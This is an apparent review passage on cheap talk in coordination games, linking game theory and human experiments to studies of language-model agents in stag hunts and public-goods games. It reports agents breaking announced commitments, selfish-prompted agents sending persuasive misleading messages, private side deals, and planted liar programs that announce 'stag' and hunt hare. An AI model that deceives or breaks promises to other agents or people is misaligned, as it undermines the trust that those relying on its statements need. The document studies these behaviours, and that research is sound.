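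The prompt also prevented a direct test of announced intentions by telling agents not to disclose their actions or strategy in their messages. An agent that followed the instructions could not write "I will play A," but it could still express goodwill or propose that both sides benefit. Agents had to choose an action by answering with a single letter, so the message was their only chance to put anything into words before they chose. The researchers ran further experiments with altered messages to find out which features of the text mattered.

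### Messages between cooperative and selfish characters

In the third comparison, natural-language messages made agents less cooperative. *When Numbers Start Talking* assigned each agent a cooperative or selfish character without telling it the other's. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3). Each pair played one round, and the researchers ran each combination 50 times. The second agent read the first agent's message before writing its own.

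Each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. A hare hunter gets 1 more when the partner hunts stag instead of hare, so, as in Aumann's game, a player who plans to hunt hare has a motive to say "stag."

When a cooperative GPT-4o agent met a selfish one, they chose stag 52 percent of the time without messages and 35 percent with them. The same pairing with Mistral Large fell to 27 percent, from about 50 percent in most other conditions. With DeepSeek-V3, it was 37 percent, compared with 88 percent in the study's other conditions taken together. Pairs of cooperative agents chose stag at least 98 percent of the time with messages, whichever model they used.

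Payoffs can rise even when cooperation falls. Suppose the cooperative agent always hunts stag and the selfish one always hunts hare. Half of all choices are stag, and the agents earn 0 and 3. If a message warns the cooperative agent and it hunts hare too, the share of stag choices falls to zero, but each agent earns 2 and their total rises from 3 to 4. This could have happened in the GPT-4o pairs, where the share of stag choices started near one half. In an exchange from the study's prisoner's dilemma, the selfish GPT-4o agent argued for defecting and then defected. In a stag hunt, a partner who believed a similarly honest message could hunt hare and earn 2 instead of 0.

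The averages don't show which agent changed its behavior, so this remains a possibility for GPT-4o, but it can't explain the result for DeepSeek-V3. When 88 percent of choices are stag, a pair earns at least 6.8 in total on average, however the choices are distributed. At 37 percent, it earns at most about 5.5. The DeepSeek-V3 pairs therefore earned less when they could send messages.

The wording of the prompts, rather than the messages themselves, may explain the result. The prompt that asked agents to write a message also told them to identify with their character and stay in it. The prompt for play without messages gave agents the same characters but omitted this reminder. A selfish agent that had just read the reminder might have hunted hare even if no message had reached its partner. The message prompt also asked agents to "be convincing," which encourages persuasion more than an honest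 exchange of plans.

Some of the results changed when the game lasted ten rounds. In the last round, GPT-4o pairs with one cooperative and one selfish agent hunted stag more often with natural-language messages than in any other condition. Pairs of selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that could talk hunted stag 4 percent of the time in the one-round game and 50 percent of the time in the last of ten rounds. Selfish DeepSeek-V3 pairs did so only 10 percent of the time in the last round. These figures come from 20 runs for each combination. According to the study's prompt template, only the final round's payoff counted, so the earlier choices were a form of cheap talk too, since agents could choose stag to signal cooperation without risking their payoff.

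### Why the results conflict

The three stag hunts differ in their payoffs and in what the prompts asked of the messages.

| Stag hunt | Confidence needed to hunt stag | Can a hare hunter gain by misleading? | What agents had to write | Stag choices, without and with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four different models, three rounds** | 3/10 that all three others hunt stag | No | One word to help them coordinate | 0%, then 48.3% as published (probably 96.7%) |
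| **Two copies of a small model, ten rounds** | 1/3 | Yes | A short sentence that doesn't reveal their choice | 71%, then 89% |
| **Cooperative and selfish GPT-4o, one round** | 2/3 | Yes | A convincing message in character | 52%, then 35% |

The pattern resembles the results from Manchester, where messages worked much better when a hare hunter had nothing to gain from a false promise. Messages helped language models most in the four-player game, where a false promise also gains a player nothing. They did harm in the two-player game with the highest threshold, where a player can gain from a false promise. But payoffs are a weak explanation, because the experiments also used different models and instructions. In the only study that kept the models and most of the prompt the same across games, messages had much the same effect in every game.

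Group size affects how much agents can gain from messages. Without messages, the mixed groups of four were stuck at the worst equilibrium. Gemma and Falcon had only one partner and a low threshold, so they mostly hunted stag even without messages. A small effect in an easy game doesn't mean the channel is useless in a harder one. None of the three experiments varied only the number of players, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from group size.

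The wording of the prompts is at least as plausible a cause. Agents cooperated more when they were prompted to coordinate, and less when some of them were prompted to stay in a selfish character. Both instructions appeared only when the channel was open, so the comparison combines the effect of the messages with the effect of being asked to write them. A cleaner experiment would give every agent the same instructions, have every agent write a message, and deliver the messages in only half the games.

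Newer models did not consistently respond better to messages. Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 are more recent than most models in these comparisons. Yet messages lowered cooperation in Mistral Large's mixed pairs, and selfish Claude pairs almost never hunted stag in a single round even when they could talk. The newest models in the four studies, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, played only without a message channel. No published comparison appears to test models released in the second half of 2026 both with and without messages. If those models also do well without messages when they know they are playing copies, a two-player game between copies will be a poor test of the value of talk. Testing it would require a harder game, such as one with several different models, a high threshold and a motive to mislead.

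## Why words change what an agent plays

Adding a message channel to a game never removes the babbling equilibrium, so standard game theory doesn't explain why the word "stag" should change anyone's action. Farrell and Rabin illustrate the problem with an employer who must give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job. Both want the job to match her ability, which only she knows. In one equilibrium, she truthfully describes her ability as high or low. In another, she says "swordfish" if it is high and "sauerkraut" if low, and the employer understands her. She could even say the opposite of the truth, as long as the employer reversed it. In the babbling equilibrium, her words have nothing to do with her ability, and the employer disregards them.

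Farrell and Rabin rule out babbling here by assuming that people share a rich language, in which a speaker can express any message and the listener will understand it. In the stag hunt, a listener can understand a message and still distrust it, so several theories add assumptions under which players who understand one another reach the efficient equilibrium.

### Negotiation and secret handshakes

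Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, studied two players who negotiate before a game whose payoffs they both know. An equilibrium is efficient if no other equilibrium is better for both players. Rabin showed that if the players talk for long enough and their behavior is in equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in their least favorite efficient equilibrium. In Aumann's stag hunt, the only efficient equilibrium is for both to hunt stag, so each gets 9. In the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1, each player is guaranteed only 1, the payoff from giving up and letting the other choose.

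The guarantee depends on players trusting their agreements. *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* describes a 1991 version of the model as assuming that players can voluntarily agree on any equilibrium and then play it. The model therefore doesn't resolve Aumann's objection that hunters have no reason to rely on such an agreement. It is more informative about games in which players trust agreements but disagree about which one to make. *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results* (2002) finds the model generally consistent with Cooper and colleagues' data on one such game, the battle of the sexes.

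Signals can move a population to an efficient equilibrium through natural selection, without trust or a shared language. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considers a population stuck in an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose everyone hunts hare and earns 7. A few newcomers have a signal that nobody else sends and that has no direct effect on payoffs, which Robson calls a secret handshake. They hunt stag with anyone who gives the signal and hare with everyone else, so they earn 9 from each other and 7 from the rest. If they are 1 percent of the population and hunters pair up at random, they average 7.02. If strategies that earn more become more common, the newcomers gradually take over.

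An impostor could give the signal and then hunt hare, which earns 8 against a genuine signaler. In Aumann's game, impostors do worse than genuine signalers as long as more than 7/8 of signalers are genuine. In a prisoner's dilemma, impostors would always do better, and the signal would eventually stop working.

The handshake also has to be a signal that nobody else is using. If the population babbles by sending every possible message at random, newcomers can't recognize one another.

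### A slight preference for honesty

In *Language, meaning and games*, Demichelis and Weibull (2008) explain why an unused message might always exist. Their players agree on what messages mean. Each action has a message that promises exactly that action, and there is also a message that promises nothing. Players care about payoffs first, but if two plans have exactly the same payoff, they choose the one that involves less lying.

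Suppose a population in equilibrium used every message. All the messages would have to earn the same payoff, or players would stop sending the worse ones. Because players prefer honesty, anyone sending a dishonest message would then switch to the empty message, which can't be a lie. Everyone who said "stag" or "hare" would therefore hunt that animal. But a hunter who said "stag" and heard "hare" would do better to hunt hare, so this can't be an equilibrium. At least one message must go unused, and newcomers can use it as their handshake.

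Players might protect themselves by hunting hare with anyone who sends an unfamiliar message. But while nobody sends that message, they lose nothing by abandoning this response, so the response can drift until newcomers can use the message safely.

Demichelis and Weibull prove that only the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable in symmetric two-player games where every action is the unique best reply to itself and one equilibrium is best for both players. Aumann's stag hunt is such a game. Both players hunting hare is still an equilibrium, for instance if everyone sends the empty message, but it can be displaced by newcomers who use a different message to recognize each other and hunt stag only together.

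The result doesn't require players to be honest. In one equilibrium, everyone says "hare" and hunts stag, but hunts hare with anyone who says something else. A player who truthfully said "stag" would lose the partner's cooperation. Demichelis and Weibull compare this to two friends who jokingly agree to meet at the bad restaurant, when each knows the other is going to the good one.

Heller (2014), in a comment also titled *Language, Meaning, and Games*, argues that the theorem depends on honesty mattering only as a tie-breaker. If lying instead has a small cost that players weigh against their other payoffs, inefficient outcomes can be stable. In Heller's example, two players each choose one of three actions. If they choose the same action, they get 3, 2 or 1 each, depending on the action. Otherwise they get nothing. Before choosing, each player sends one of four messages, three of which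 promise a different action and one of which promises nothing. Without lying costs, the players send all four equally often, then choose the worst action if their messages match and the middle one if they don't. They average 1.75 each, and the outcome is stable because every message is already in use.

A small penalty for lying only changes how often players send each message. Since nobody chooses the best action, promising it is always a lie. If the penalty is 0.1, Heller's formulas imply that players make this promise about 20 percent of the time and send the empty message about 30 percent. The rarer message is less likely to match the partner's, and matching messages lead to the worst action. This advantage offsets the penalty, so players earn about 1.70 with either message.

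Heller also notes that other tie-breakers have the same effect as honesty. For example, the efficient outcome would be the only stable one if one message were slightly harder to pronounce than another and players cared about this only when payoffs were equal. In games with two actions, including the stag hunt, earlier research had found that only nearly efficient outcomes are stable if there are enough messages, even if the messages are meaningless. Demichelis and Weibull attribute their result to the common understanding of language, but Heller's examples suggest that having a spare message may be enough.

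### Talking without a time limit

In *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, Jamison (2020) considers players who can talk for as long as they like. They begin with a shared forecast of what each will do, and each announces an action in every round. At first, an announcement is credible if the action is part of some equilibrium. After that, it is credible only if the action is nearly the best reply to the forecast for the other player, or to the average of the other player's credible announcements so far. Each credible announcement moves the forecast a little. A player can also discard their own record and start again.

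If the conversation settles down, the players enter the game believing what it settled on, which Jamison proves must be at least approximately an equilibrium. The second result is that the conversation leads to an efficient equilibrium in almost all two-player games if players avoid any way of talking that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse.

In Jamison's stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare. If they differ, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A player should hunt stag only if they are more than 75 percent sure that their partner will too. Suppose the initial forecast gives stag a 10 percent chance and has the same weight as 100 announcements. If both players keep announcing stag, the forecast passes 75 percent after 261 rounds. Until then their announcements still count, because stag is the best reply to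 the other player's announcements. The players lose nothing by waiting, since only the final game affects their payoffs. If one keeps announcing hare, the other can go back to hare too.

Jamison answers Aumann by arguing that rational players know they will end up in an equilibrium. They can't trick a partner into hunting stag alone, so a player who announces stag must be aiming for the outcome where both hunt stag. However, the model excludes babbling by assumption, because players can't ignore an announcement that counts.

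### Meanings learned from human text

Language models start a game with the shared vocabulary that economists have to assume. They learned what words mean from human writing, so they don't need to work out a code during play. In the four-player stag hunt, for example, agents mostly just said "stag."

The evolutionary theories fit the experiments on language models less well. In those theories, strategies spread because they earn more, but the experiments used existing models and didn't retrain them on the results. The theories of Rabin and Jamison require long conversations, but most of the agents sent one short message per round. The closest match is Farrell and Rabin's view that the listener starts with the literal meaning and then considers whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Level-k models similarly start from speakers who tell the truth by default.

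Training on text teaches a model the literal meaning of a message, but the model may not consider whether the speaker is credible. Text can also affect a language model in a way that these theories don't include. The model chooses each word based on the text before it, so a friendly sentence in the prompt could make one answer more likely, or make the model's answers more consistent, without changing what the model expects its partner to do.

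If messages work by changing expectations, their effect should depend on what they contain and who sent them. If the text directly makes the model's output more consistent, unrelated text might help too.

### Replaying decisions with a different message

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari tested which aspects of a message make play more stable. They took 20 ten-round matches with messages for every combination of model, game and framing, for a total of 38,400 decisions. They then presented each decision to the model again with the same history but a different current message. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they could measure how likely the agent was to answer A (the cooperative action) instead of only recording which letter it chose.

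Let *p* be the probability of A in one round and *q* the probability in the next. If the two choices are independent draws, they differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. The researchers call this expected switching and split it into two parts:

expected switching = (*q* − *p*)² + [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]

The squared term is drift, or how far the agent's preference moves between rounds. The part in square brackets is uncertainty, or how undecided the agent is within each round.

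| Probability of A, first round | Probability of A, next round | Drift | Uncertainty | Expected switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The first agent switches because it has no preference. The last has a strong preference in each round, but the preference reverses.

The next table shows how much each text reduced expected switching, in percentage points, compared with deleting the current message. Negative numbers mean the text made play less steady. The unrelated text was a few plain facts, such as that the sky is blue and seven is odd.

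| Text before the decision | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner's message** | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| **Agent's own message, presented as the partner's** | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Partner's message, presented as the agent's own** | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| **Agent's own message** | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| **Unrelated text** | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
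| **Unrelated text, presented as the partner's** | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The effect of a message on Qwen depended heavily on who appeared to have sent it. The partner's message had only a third of its usual effect when the prompt presented it as Qwen's own. Qwen's own message worked as well as the partner's when the prompt attributed it to the partner. A change in what Qwen expected its partner to do would explain both results, since an agent learns about its partner only from messages it thinks the partner sent.

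But the unrelated facts, which contain no information about the partner, also made Qwen steadier, with more than half the effect of a real message. When the prompt attributed the same facts to the partner, they made Qwen less steady. Perhaps a partner who answers a strategic problem by saying that grass is green seems unreliable, or perhaps the odd prompt disrupted the output.

Expected switching has two parts, Qwen's uncertainty within a round and the drift in its preference from one round to the next. Unrelated text reduced uncertainty by 6.4 points and drift by 1.0, while the partner's message reduced them by 8.7 and 4.2. Unrelated text therefore produced about three quarters of the message's effect on uncertainty but only about a quarter of its effect on drift.

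Falcon responded slightly more to the unrelated facts than to its partner's real message, which suggests that most of the effect came from the presence of text rather than from what the partner said. For Gemma and Granite, a real message reduced uncertainty but increased drift, so it had almost no overall effect.

Granite's result is surprising because the message channel reduced its switching by 73.5 points in the full games. But the replays removed only the latest message, so they are quite different from games that never had a channel. The earlier messages and a record of steadier play were still in the conversation, and the researchers suggest that this history may explain Granite's steadiness.

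### What the partner did last

A second experiment varied the partner's latest action as well as its message. In the prompt, the agent had just played A and its partner had played either A or B. The partner then sent a new message saying it would pursue either the mutually beneficial outcome or its own highest possible score. The table shows how many points higher expected switching was after the self-interested message than after the cooperative one.

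| Model | Partner had played A | Partner had played B |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | 3.2 | −3.6 |
| **Falcon** | 39.8 | −0.8 |
| **Gemma** | 11.9 | −24.3 |
| **Granite** | 19.9 | −12.7 |

Agents generally played more steadily when their partner's message matched its last action. After the partner cooperated, all four models were steadier if its message was also cooperative. After it defected, Qwen, Gemma and Granite were steadier if its message was self-interested, while the message made almost no difference to Falcon. A cooperative message can therefore make play less steady when it follows a defection, so averaging over both histories can hide a strong response to messages.

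This pattern appeared early in the games and did not grow over the rounds, so it doesn't look like trust built through experience. The researchers measure its strength as half the difference between the two columns. It was by far the weakest in Qwen, at 3.4 points compared with 16 to 20 for the other models, although Qwen had responded most to its partner's messages in the first experiment.

Most of the models responded to what their partner had said and done about as strongly in Harmony, where A is the better action whatever the partner does, as in the stag hunt. Falcon scored about 19.5 points in both games, Granite scored 17.0 in the stag hunt and 17.8 in Harmony, and Qwen scored 6.7 and 6.2. Gemma showed a clearer difference, with 19.0 in the stag hunt and 13.7 in Harmony. An agent that uses its expectations to maximize its payoff should respond much more strongly in the stag hunt.

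### A direction inside the model

In the third experiment, the researchers examined the internal computations of Qwen and Falcon while they played the prisoner's dilemma. Both models process text in 28 layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The researchers recorded the activations just before the agent chose an action, after either the cooperative or the self-interested message. The partner had last played A in half the cases and B in the other half. The difference between the average activations for the two messages gives a direction in the space of possible activations.

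They then ran new games in which they removed this direction from one layer whenever the agent chose an action:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *d* is the direction scaled to length one, and *h* · *d* measures how strongly the activations point that way. The agents wrote their messages as usual. For each layer they tested, the researchers compared 60 altered games with 60 unaltered ones.

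Removing the direction at layer 20, 22 or 24 significantly increased switching in both models. Removing it at layer 26 did so only in Falcon, and removing it at layer 18 or earlier did so in neither. Falcon's largest increase was 58 points, at layer 20. Qwen's largest was at layer 22, where switching rose from 6 to 70 percent. Without any messages, Qwen had switched 85 percent of the time in this game.

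The altered Qwen was still decisive within each round, with an average certainty about equal to giving one letter a probability of 97 percent, but the letter it preferred kept changing from round to round. In the formula, removing the direction increased drift much more than uncertainty.

These results show that steady play depends on something in the later layers, but not what it represents. The two messages favor different actions and also suggest different things about the partner, so the direction might represent the partner's intention or just a leaning toward A. The researchers did not remove random directions for comparison, so other changes to those layers might have been equally disruptive. They also did not show that ordinary messages affect play through this direction.

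### Telling expectations from the effect of text

The strongest evidence that messages change what a model expects its partner to do is that Qwen responds differently when a message appears to come from its partner than when it appears to be its own. But Qwen could also do this without predicting what its partner will do. People in human writing often answer a friendly proposal in a friendly way, and a model that reproduced this pattern would show the same difference.

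An agent that believes its partner will hunt stag should become more likely to hunt stag itself. Expected switching can't show whether a message moves the agent toward stag or toward hare, because it treats the two choices alike. If one message makes the agent certain to hunt stag and another makes it certain to hunt hare, expected switching is zero in both cases. Agents did cooperate more in the full games when they could send messages, but those games also differed in their histories and instructions.

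A direct test would ask agents after each message how likely their partner is to hunt stag, and compare the answers with the agents' actions. Ellingsen and colleagues examined both beliefs and behavior in experiments with people.

Another test would keep the message and history the same and change only the payoffs. Suppose a message raises an agent's estimate that its partner will hunt stag from 50 to 80 percent. If hunting stag is worthwhile only when that estimate is above 2/3, an agent that acts on its estimate should switch from hare to stag. If the threshold is 1/3, as in these researchers' stag hunt, it should hunt stag with or without the message, and if the threshold is 7/8, it should hunt hare either way. If the text itself makes the agent's output more consistent, the message should have a similar effect at all three thresholds.

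## Larger groups, hidden messages and planted liars

When a stag hunt needs a whole group, each of the other players must be more reliable than a single partner would have to be in a two-player hunt. Players therefore need more reassurance from messages.

In the four-player stag hunt, stag pays 10 if all four choose it and otherwise nothing, while hare always pays 3. Suppose each of the other three hunts stag with probability *p* and they choose independently. All three hunt stag with probability *p*³, so stag pays 10*p*³ on average. It is the better choice if

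10*p*³ > 3, or *p* > 0.67.

In the five-player weakest-link game, one more step of effort costs 2 and adds 3 if all four others go at least as high. If each does so with independent probability *p*, the step is worthwhile if

3*p*⁴ > 2, or *p* > 0.90.

The same calculation for other group sizes gives the confidence a player needs in each of the others.

| Players | Stag hunt (10 or 3) | One more step in the weakest-link game |
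|---|---|---|
| **2** | 30% | 67% |
| **3** | 55% | 82% |
| **4** | 67% | 87% |
| **5** | 74% | 90% |
| **6** | 79% | 92% |
| **9** | 86% | 95% |

Larger groups can fail more often even if their members are just as reliable. If every player keeps their word 90 percent of the time, a player with eight partners can count on all of them only 43 percent of the time. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned public announcements to nine language models and found that the models departed from these announcements about 57 percent of the time, both in groups of three and in groups of five.

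The table is pessimistic because it treats the players' choices as independent. If the other players always act alike, they all hunt stag as often as any one of them does, so 30 percent confidence is enough to justify hunting stag in a group of any size. A message that everyone reads can also help by making the listeners more likely to choose alike. In El Mir and colleagues' four-player groups without a liar, agents hunted stag 89 percent of the time. If they had chosen independently at that rate, all four would have hunted stag in about 63 percent of rounds, but they did so in 77 percent.

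### People in the weakest-link game

When van Huyck and colleagues had groups of people play the weakest-link game without talking, efforts quickly fell to the lowest level. The players understood the payoffs. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) describes them as uncertain only about what the others would choose.

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, repeated the game with and without messages at the University of Pittsburgh. Nine people chose efforts from 1 to 7 in each of eight rounds, and each received

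payoff = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each player gets $1.30 if all nine choose 7, and $0.70 if all choose 1. Choosing one number higher costs a player 10 cents and adds 20 cents if everyone else chooses at least that number, so it raises earnings on average when the chance of that is above one half. If the eight others choose independently, each must be about 92 percent likely to choose at least that number.

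Without messages, about 80 percent of people chose 7 in the first round. If each player chooses 7 with a probability of 80 percent, the chance that all eight of a player's partners do so is only 17 percent. In three of the four sessions, someone chose 1 in the first round, and the others soon lowered their efforts. Average earnings over the eight rounds were about $4.44, less than the $5.60 each player would have earned by choosing 1 every time.

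In eight other sessions, everyone announced a number before each round, and a screen showed how many people had announced each number. Average earnings rose to about $7.60. In six of the eight sessions, most players were choosing 7 by the last round, compared with none of the four sessions without messages. With so few sessions, the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, but Blume and Ortmann note that earlier experiments without messages had consistently ended the same way as those four.

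A single low choice limits everyone's reward, so a group can miss the best outcome even when a majority chooses 7. Players earned the full $10.40 each in only one session with messages. In another, they averaged $3.90, less than in any session without messages.

About 80 percent of players again chose 7 in the first round, so the announcements did not raise effort at the start, but they helped in later rounds. After each round, players learned their own payoff and the group's lowest effort, but not what anyone else had chosen, so they could not tell whether a low number meant that one person had been cautious or that nearly everyone had. Players who could talk then saw how many of the others were still proposing 7. Blume and Ortmann suggest that repeated messages served as a kind of negotiation between players who expected different things.

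Most players did what they announced. In the first round, 86 percent of those who announced 7 chose it. At that rate, the chance that eight such partners would all keep their word is still only about 30 percent. In the two sessions that failed, many people announced 7 and then chose less. One of these groups fell to the lowest effort, and the other settled around 4 and 5.

Blume and Ortmann also tested a game in which the reward depends on the group's median effort, so one cautious player can't spoil the result. Most players ended up choosing 7 in two of eight sessions without messages and in seven of eight with them. The payoffs and the college differed between the two games, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much it matters that one player can spoil the result.

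### Agents that see only some of the messages

Everyone in these sessions saw all the announcements. Software often connects agents so that one agent's message reaches only some of the others. El Mir and colleagues tested this kind of limited communication in the four-player stag hunt, using the one-word broadcasts that *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* introduced. They ran 12 conditions, each with 20 five-round trials for each of three line-ups of models. The main line-up was Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

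In a ring, each agent saw the words of its two neighbors but not those of the agent opposite. In a star, the central agent saw every word, and the outer agents saw only the center's. Some groups were told what they could and couldn't see, while others received the filtered messages with no hint that any were missing. The table shows how often all four agents in the main line-up hunted stag.

| Messages visible | Agents told about visibility | Agents not told |
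|---|---|---|
| **All** | 70% | 100% |
| **Two neighbors' (ring)** | 5% | 100% |
| **Center sees all, others see only the center's (star)** | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing information itself did little damage. They conjecture that agents who know about unseen messages worry about the intentions behind them, while agents who don't know take the visible messages at face value.

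An agent in the ring could reasonably worry, because it knows that it can't see the word of the player opposite and that that player can't see the agent's word. The player opposite may therefore hesitate, and the agent, knowing this, may hesitate too. A broadcast removes this doubt if everyone knows that everyone has seen it.

But the prompts for untold groups left out the number of players as well as the information about visibility, referring only to "a group of players." This could have made the game look easier. An agent in the ring that saw two neighbors' words might have assumed it was in a three-player game, where it needs 55 percent confidence in each partner instead of 67. An outer agent in the star might have assumed it had only one partner, in which case 30 percent confidence is enough.

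The prompt's wording mattered even when groups saw every message. These groups succeeded 100 percent of the time with the untold prompt, 70 percent when the prompt stated that all the words were visible, and 77 percent in the ordinary game, whose prompt gave the number of players but didn't discuss visibility.

The instructions for told groups also included a request to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" In untold groups, the software removed hidden players' past actions as well as their words, so an agent whose unseen partner had hunted hare in one round would not see that action in its record in the next.

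The added question probably can't explain the whole collapse. The published prompt templates include it in all the told conditions, even the one where agents saw everything and still succeeded 70 percent of the time. The fall from 70 to 5 percent between that condition and the ring is better evidence that known gaps in communication do harm. An experiment could separate the effect of the knowledge from that of the gaps by mentioning the number of players in every prompt, keeping everyone's past actions visible, and varying only whether messages are missing and whether agents know it.

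In the told ring, Llama hunted stag 67 percent of the time and Qwen 59 percent, but Mixtral and DeepSeek did so only 7 and 8 percent of the time. The hunt needs all four players, so Mixtral and DeepSeek alone prevented almost every success.

Private messages also did less for cooperation than public ones in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), in which groups of language models decided how much to contribute to a common pool. Average cooperation was 59 percent without messages, 70 percent with only private ones, and 92 percent with public ones. Gemini's cooperation fell from 55.5 percent without messages to 31.5 percent with private ones. According to the study, private messages led to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce, while public messages established norms that agents then followed. Each agent could gain by leaving the contributions to others, which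 is not the case in a stag hunt, so the result supports making messages public but doesn't explain the collapse in the ring.

El Mir and colleagues go further and say that telling agents about the communication network could be a security weakness. Their prompts were mismatched, so that is a doubtful reason to keep agents uninformed. The agents that weren't told about the network did well because the players they couldn't see were also hunting stag. If one of those players had been unreliable, agents that didn't know it existed would have had no reason to be careful.

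### One agent that always lies

In other trials, El Mir and colleagues replaced one or two of the models with a program that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. The remaining agents did not know about the planted programs, but they saw what every player had said and done in earlier rounds. Another condition used an intermittent liar, which always announced "stag" but hunted hare only half the time, at random. The table shows how often the ordinary agents hunted stag.

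| Round | No liar | One permanent liar | Two permanent liars | One intermittent liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| **2** | 91% | 43% | 23% | 62% |
| **3** | 86% | 43% | 30% | 50% |
| **4** | 86% | 27% | 30% | 48% |
| **5** | 85% | 38% | 33% | 48% |

Nearly all the agents trusted the announcements at first, but most stopped hunting stag after one broken promise. So, at least for these models, what players have done soon outweighs what they say. One Mixtral agent wrote in round 2 that another player had said "stag" and hunted hare. The Mixtral agent had just broadcast "commit" itself, but it then hunted hare for the rest of the game. A planted liar can thus lead other agents to break their own promises, which gives the rest of the group even more reason for distrust.

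The headline result, that a single permanent liar eliminates group cooperation, follows from the rules of the game. Cooperation requires all four players to hunt stag, and the lying program never does, so nothing the other three did could have raised the success rate above zero.

Once an agent is sure that one player will always hunt hare, it should also hunt hare and take the payoff of 3. Many of the ordinary agents kept hunting stag. El Mir and colleagues describe them as detecting the betrayal but failing to adapt collectively, but the stag hunt could not have succeeded however the ordinary agents adapted.

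An agent can't be sure of this after one round, however. Suppose four rounds remain, and the agent is deciding whether to try stag once more before giving up. Let *x* be the probability that everyone hunts stag this time and continues to do so afterwards. If the attempt works, the agent gets 40 over the four rounds. If not, it gets nothing in this round and 9 from hunting hare in the other three. Giving up at once yields 12. Trying again is better if

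40*x* + 9(1 − *x*) > 12, or *x* > 0.10.

A second chance is therefore worth giving even if it will probably fail. In the last round, with no future gains left, the agent would need *x* to be above 0.30. The published prompts give the number of the current round but not the total, so agents could not know which round was the last.

Unlike the insincere speaker in Aumann's game, the planted liar gains nothing by being believed, and each listener who believes it gets 0 instead of 3. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would do far better to keep its promise and collect 10. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of a saboteur or a malfunctioning agent, but not of an agent that lies for profit.

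### The intermittent liar

With an intermittent liar, success is possible whenever the liar happens to hunt stag. All four players hunted stag in 12 percent of rounds.

The three ordinary agents are then playing a smaller stag hunt among themselves. If all three always hunt stag, they get 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. Hare still pays 3. So even if they know exactly how the liar behaves, they do better by all ignoring its lapses than by all giving up. But each of them needs the other two to stay. If each of those two hunts stag with independent probability *p*, stag is the better choice only if

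10 × 0.5 × *p*² > 3, or *p* > 0.77.

The actual rate fell below that by round 2 and ended at 48 percent, so hunting hare had become the better choice for each agent. The ordinary agents averaged 2.37 per round, compared with 5 if they had all kept hunting stag and 3 if they had all hunted hare. Much of the loss came from the agents' doubts about one another, which messages might have reduced. The liar always said "stag," so its message carried no information, but the other three could still have used theirs to agree to keep hunting stag.

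El Mir and colleagues report that the intermittent liar earned 11 percent more than the others and conclude that it captured the gains from their cooperation. The liar averaged 2.64 and the others 2.37, but the margins of error are about 0.8 and 0.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The liar would have earned 3 by hunting hare every time, and agents in groups without a liar averaged 8.

### Models that quit and models that persist

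The models differed sharply, which the averages don't show. El Mir and colleagues checked whether each agent, after first seeing a player announce "stag" and hunt hare, hunted hare in every remaining round. They called a model "defection-prone" if it did this in more than half its trials and "cooperation-persistent" otherwise. They also repeated the experiment with different group sizes, adding GPT-4o to make five players and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make six. The table counts the trials in which each model switched permanently to hare, combining all the four-player runs with one permanent liar.

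| Model | Four players | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixtral 8x22B** | 62 of 62 | 11 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 45 of 46 | 14 of 14 | 15 of 17 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 17 of 17 | – | 8 of 14 |
| **GPT-4o** | 27 of 27 | 5 of 11 | 5 of 16 |
| **Qwen 2.5 72B** | 11 of 58 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 18 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 3 of 30 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 18 |

Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always quit, while Qwen and Llama usually didn't. In one trial, a Qwen agent still hunted stag in the fifth round. It acknowledged that another player had hunted hare every time, but took the repeated friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust.

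GPT-4o doesn't fit either category. It quit in all 27 of its four-player trials but in only 10 of 27 trials in larger groups, so the study labels it "defection-prone" in one table and "cooperation-persistent" in another. El Mir and colleagues attribute this to the other models in the group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also quit much less consistently in the six-player game. This is the opposite of what we would expect from group size alone, because an agent has less reason to keep hunting stag when it needs more partners.

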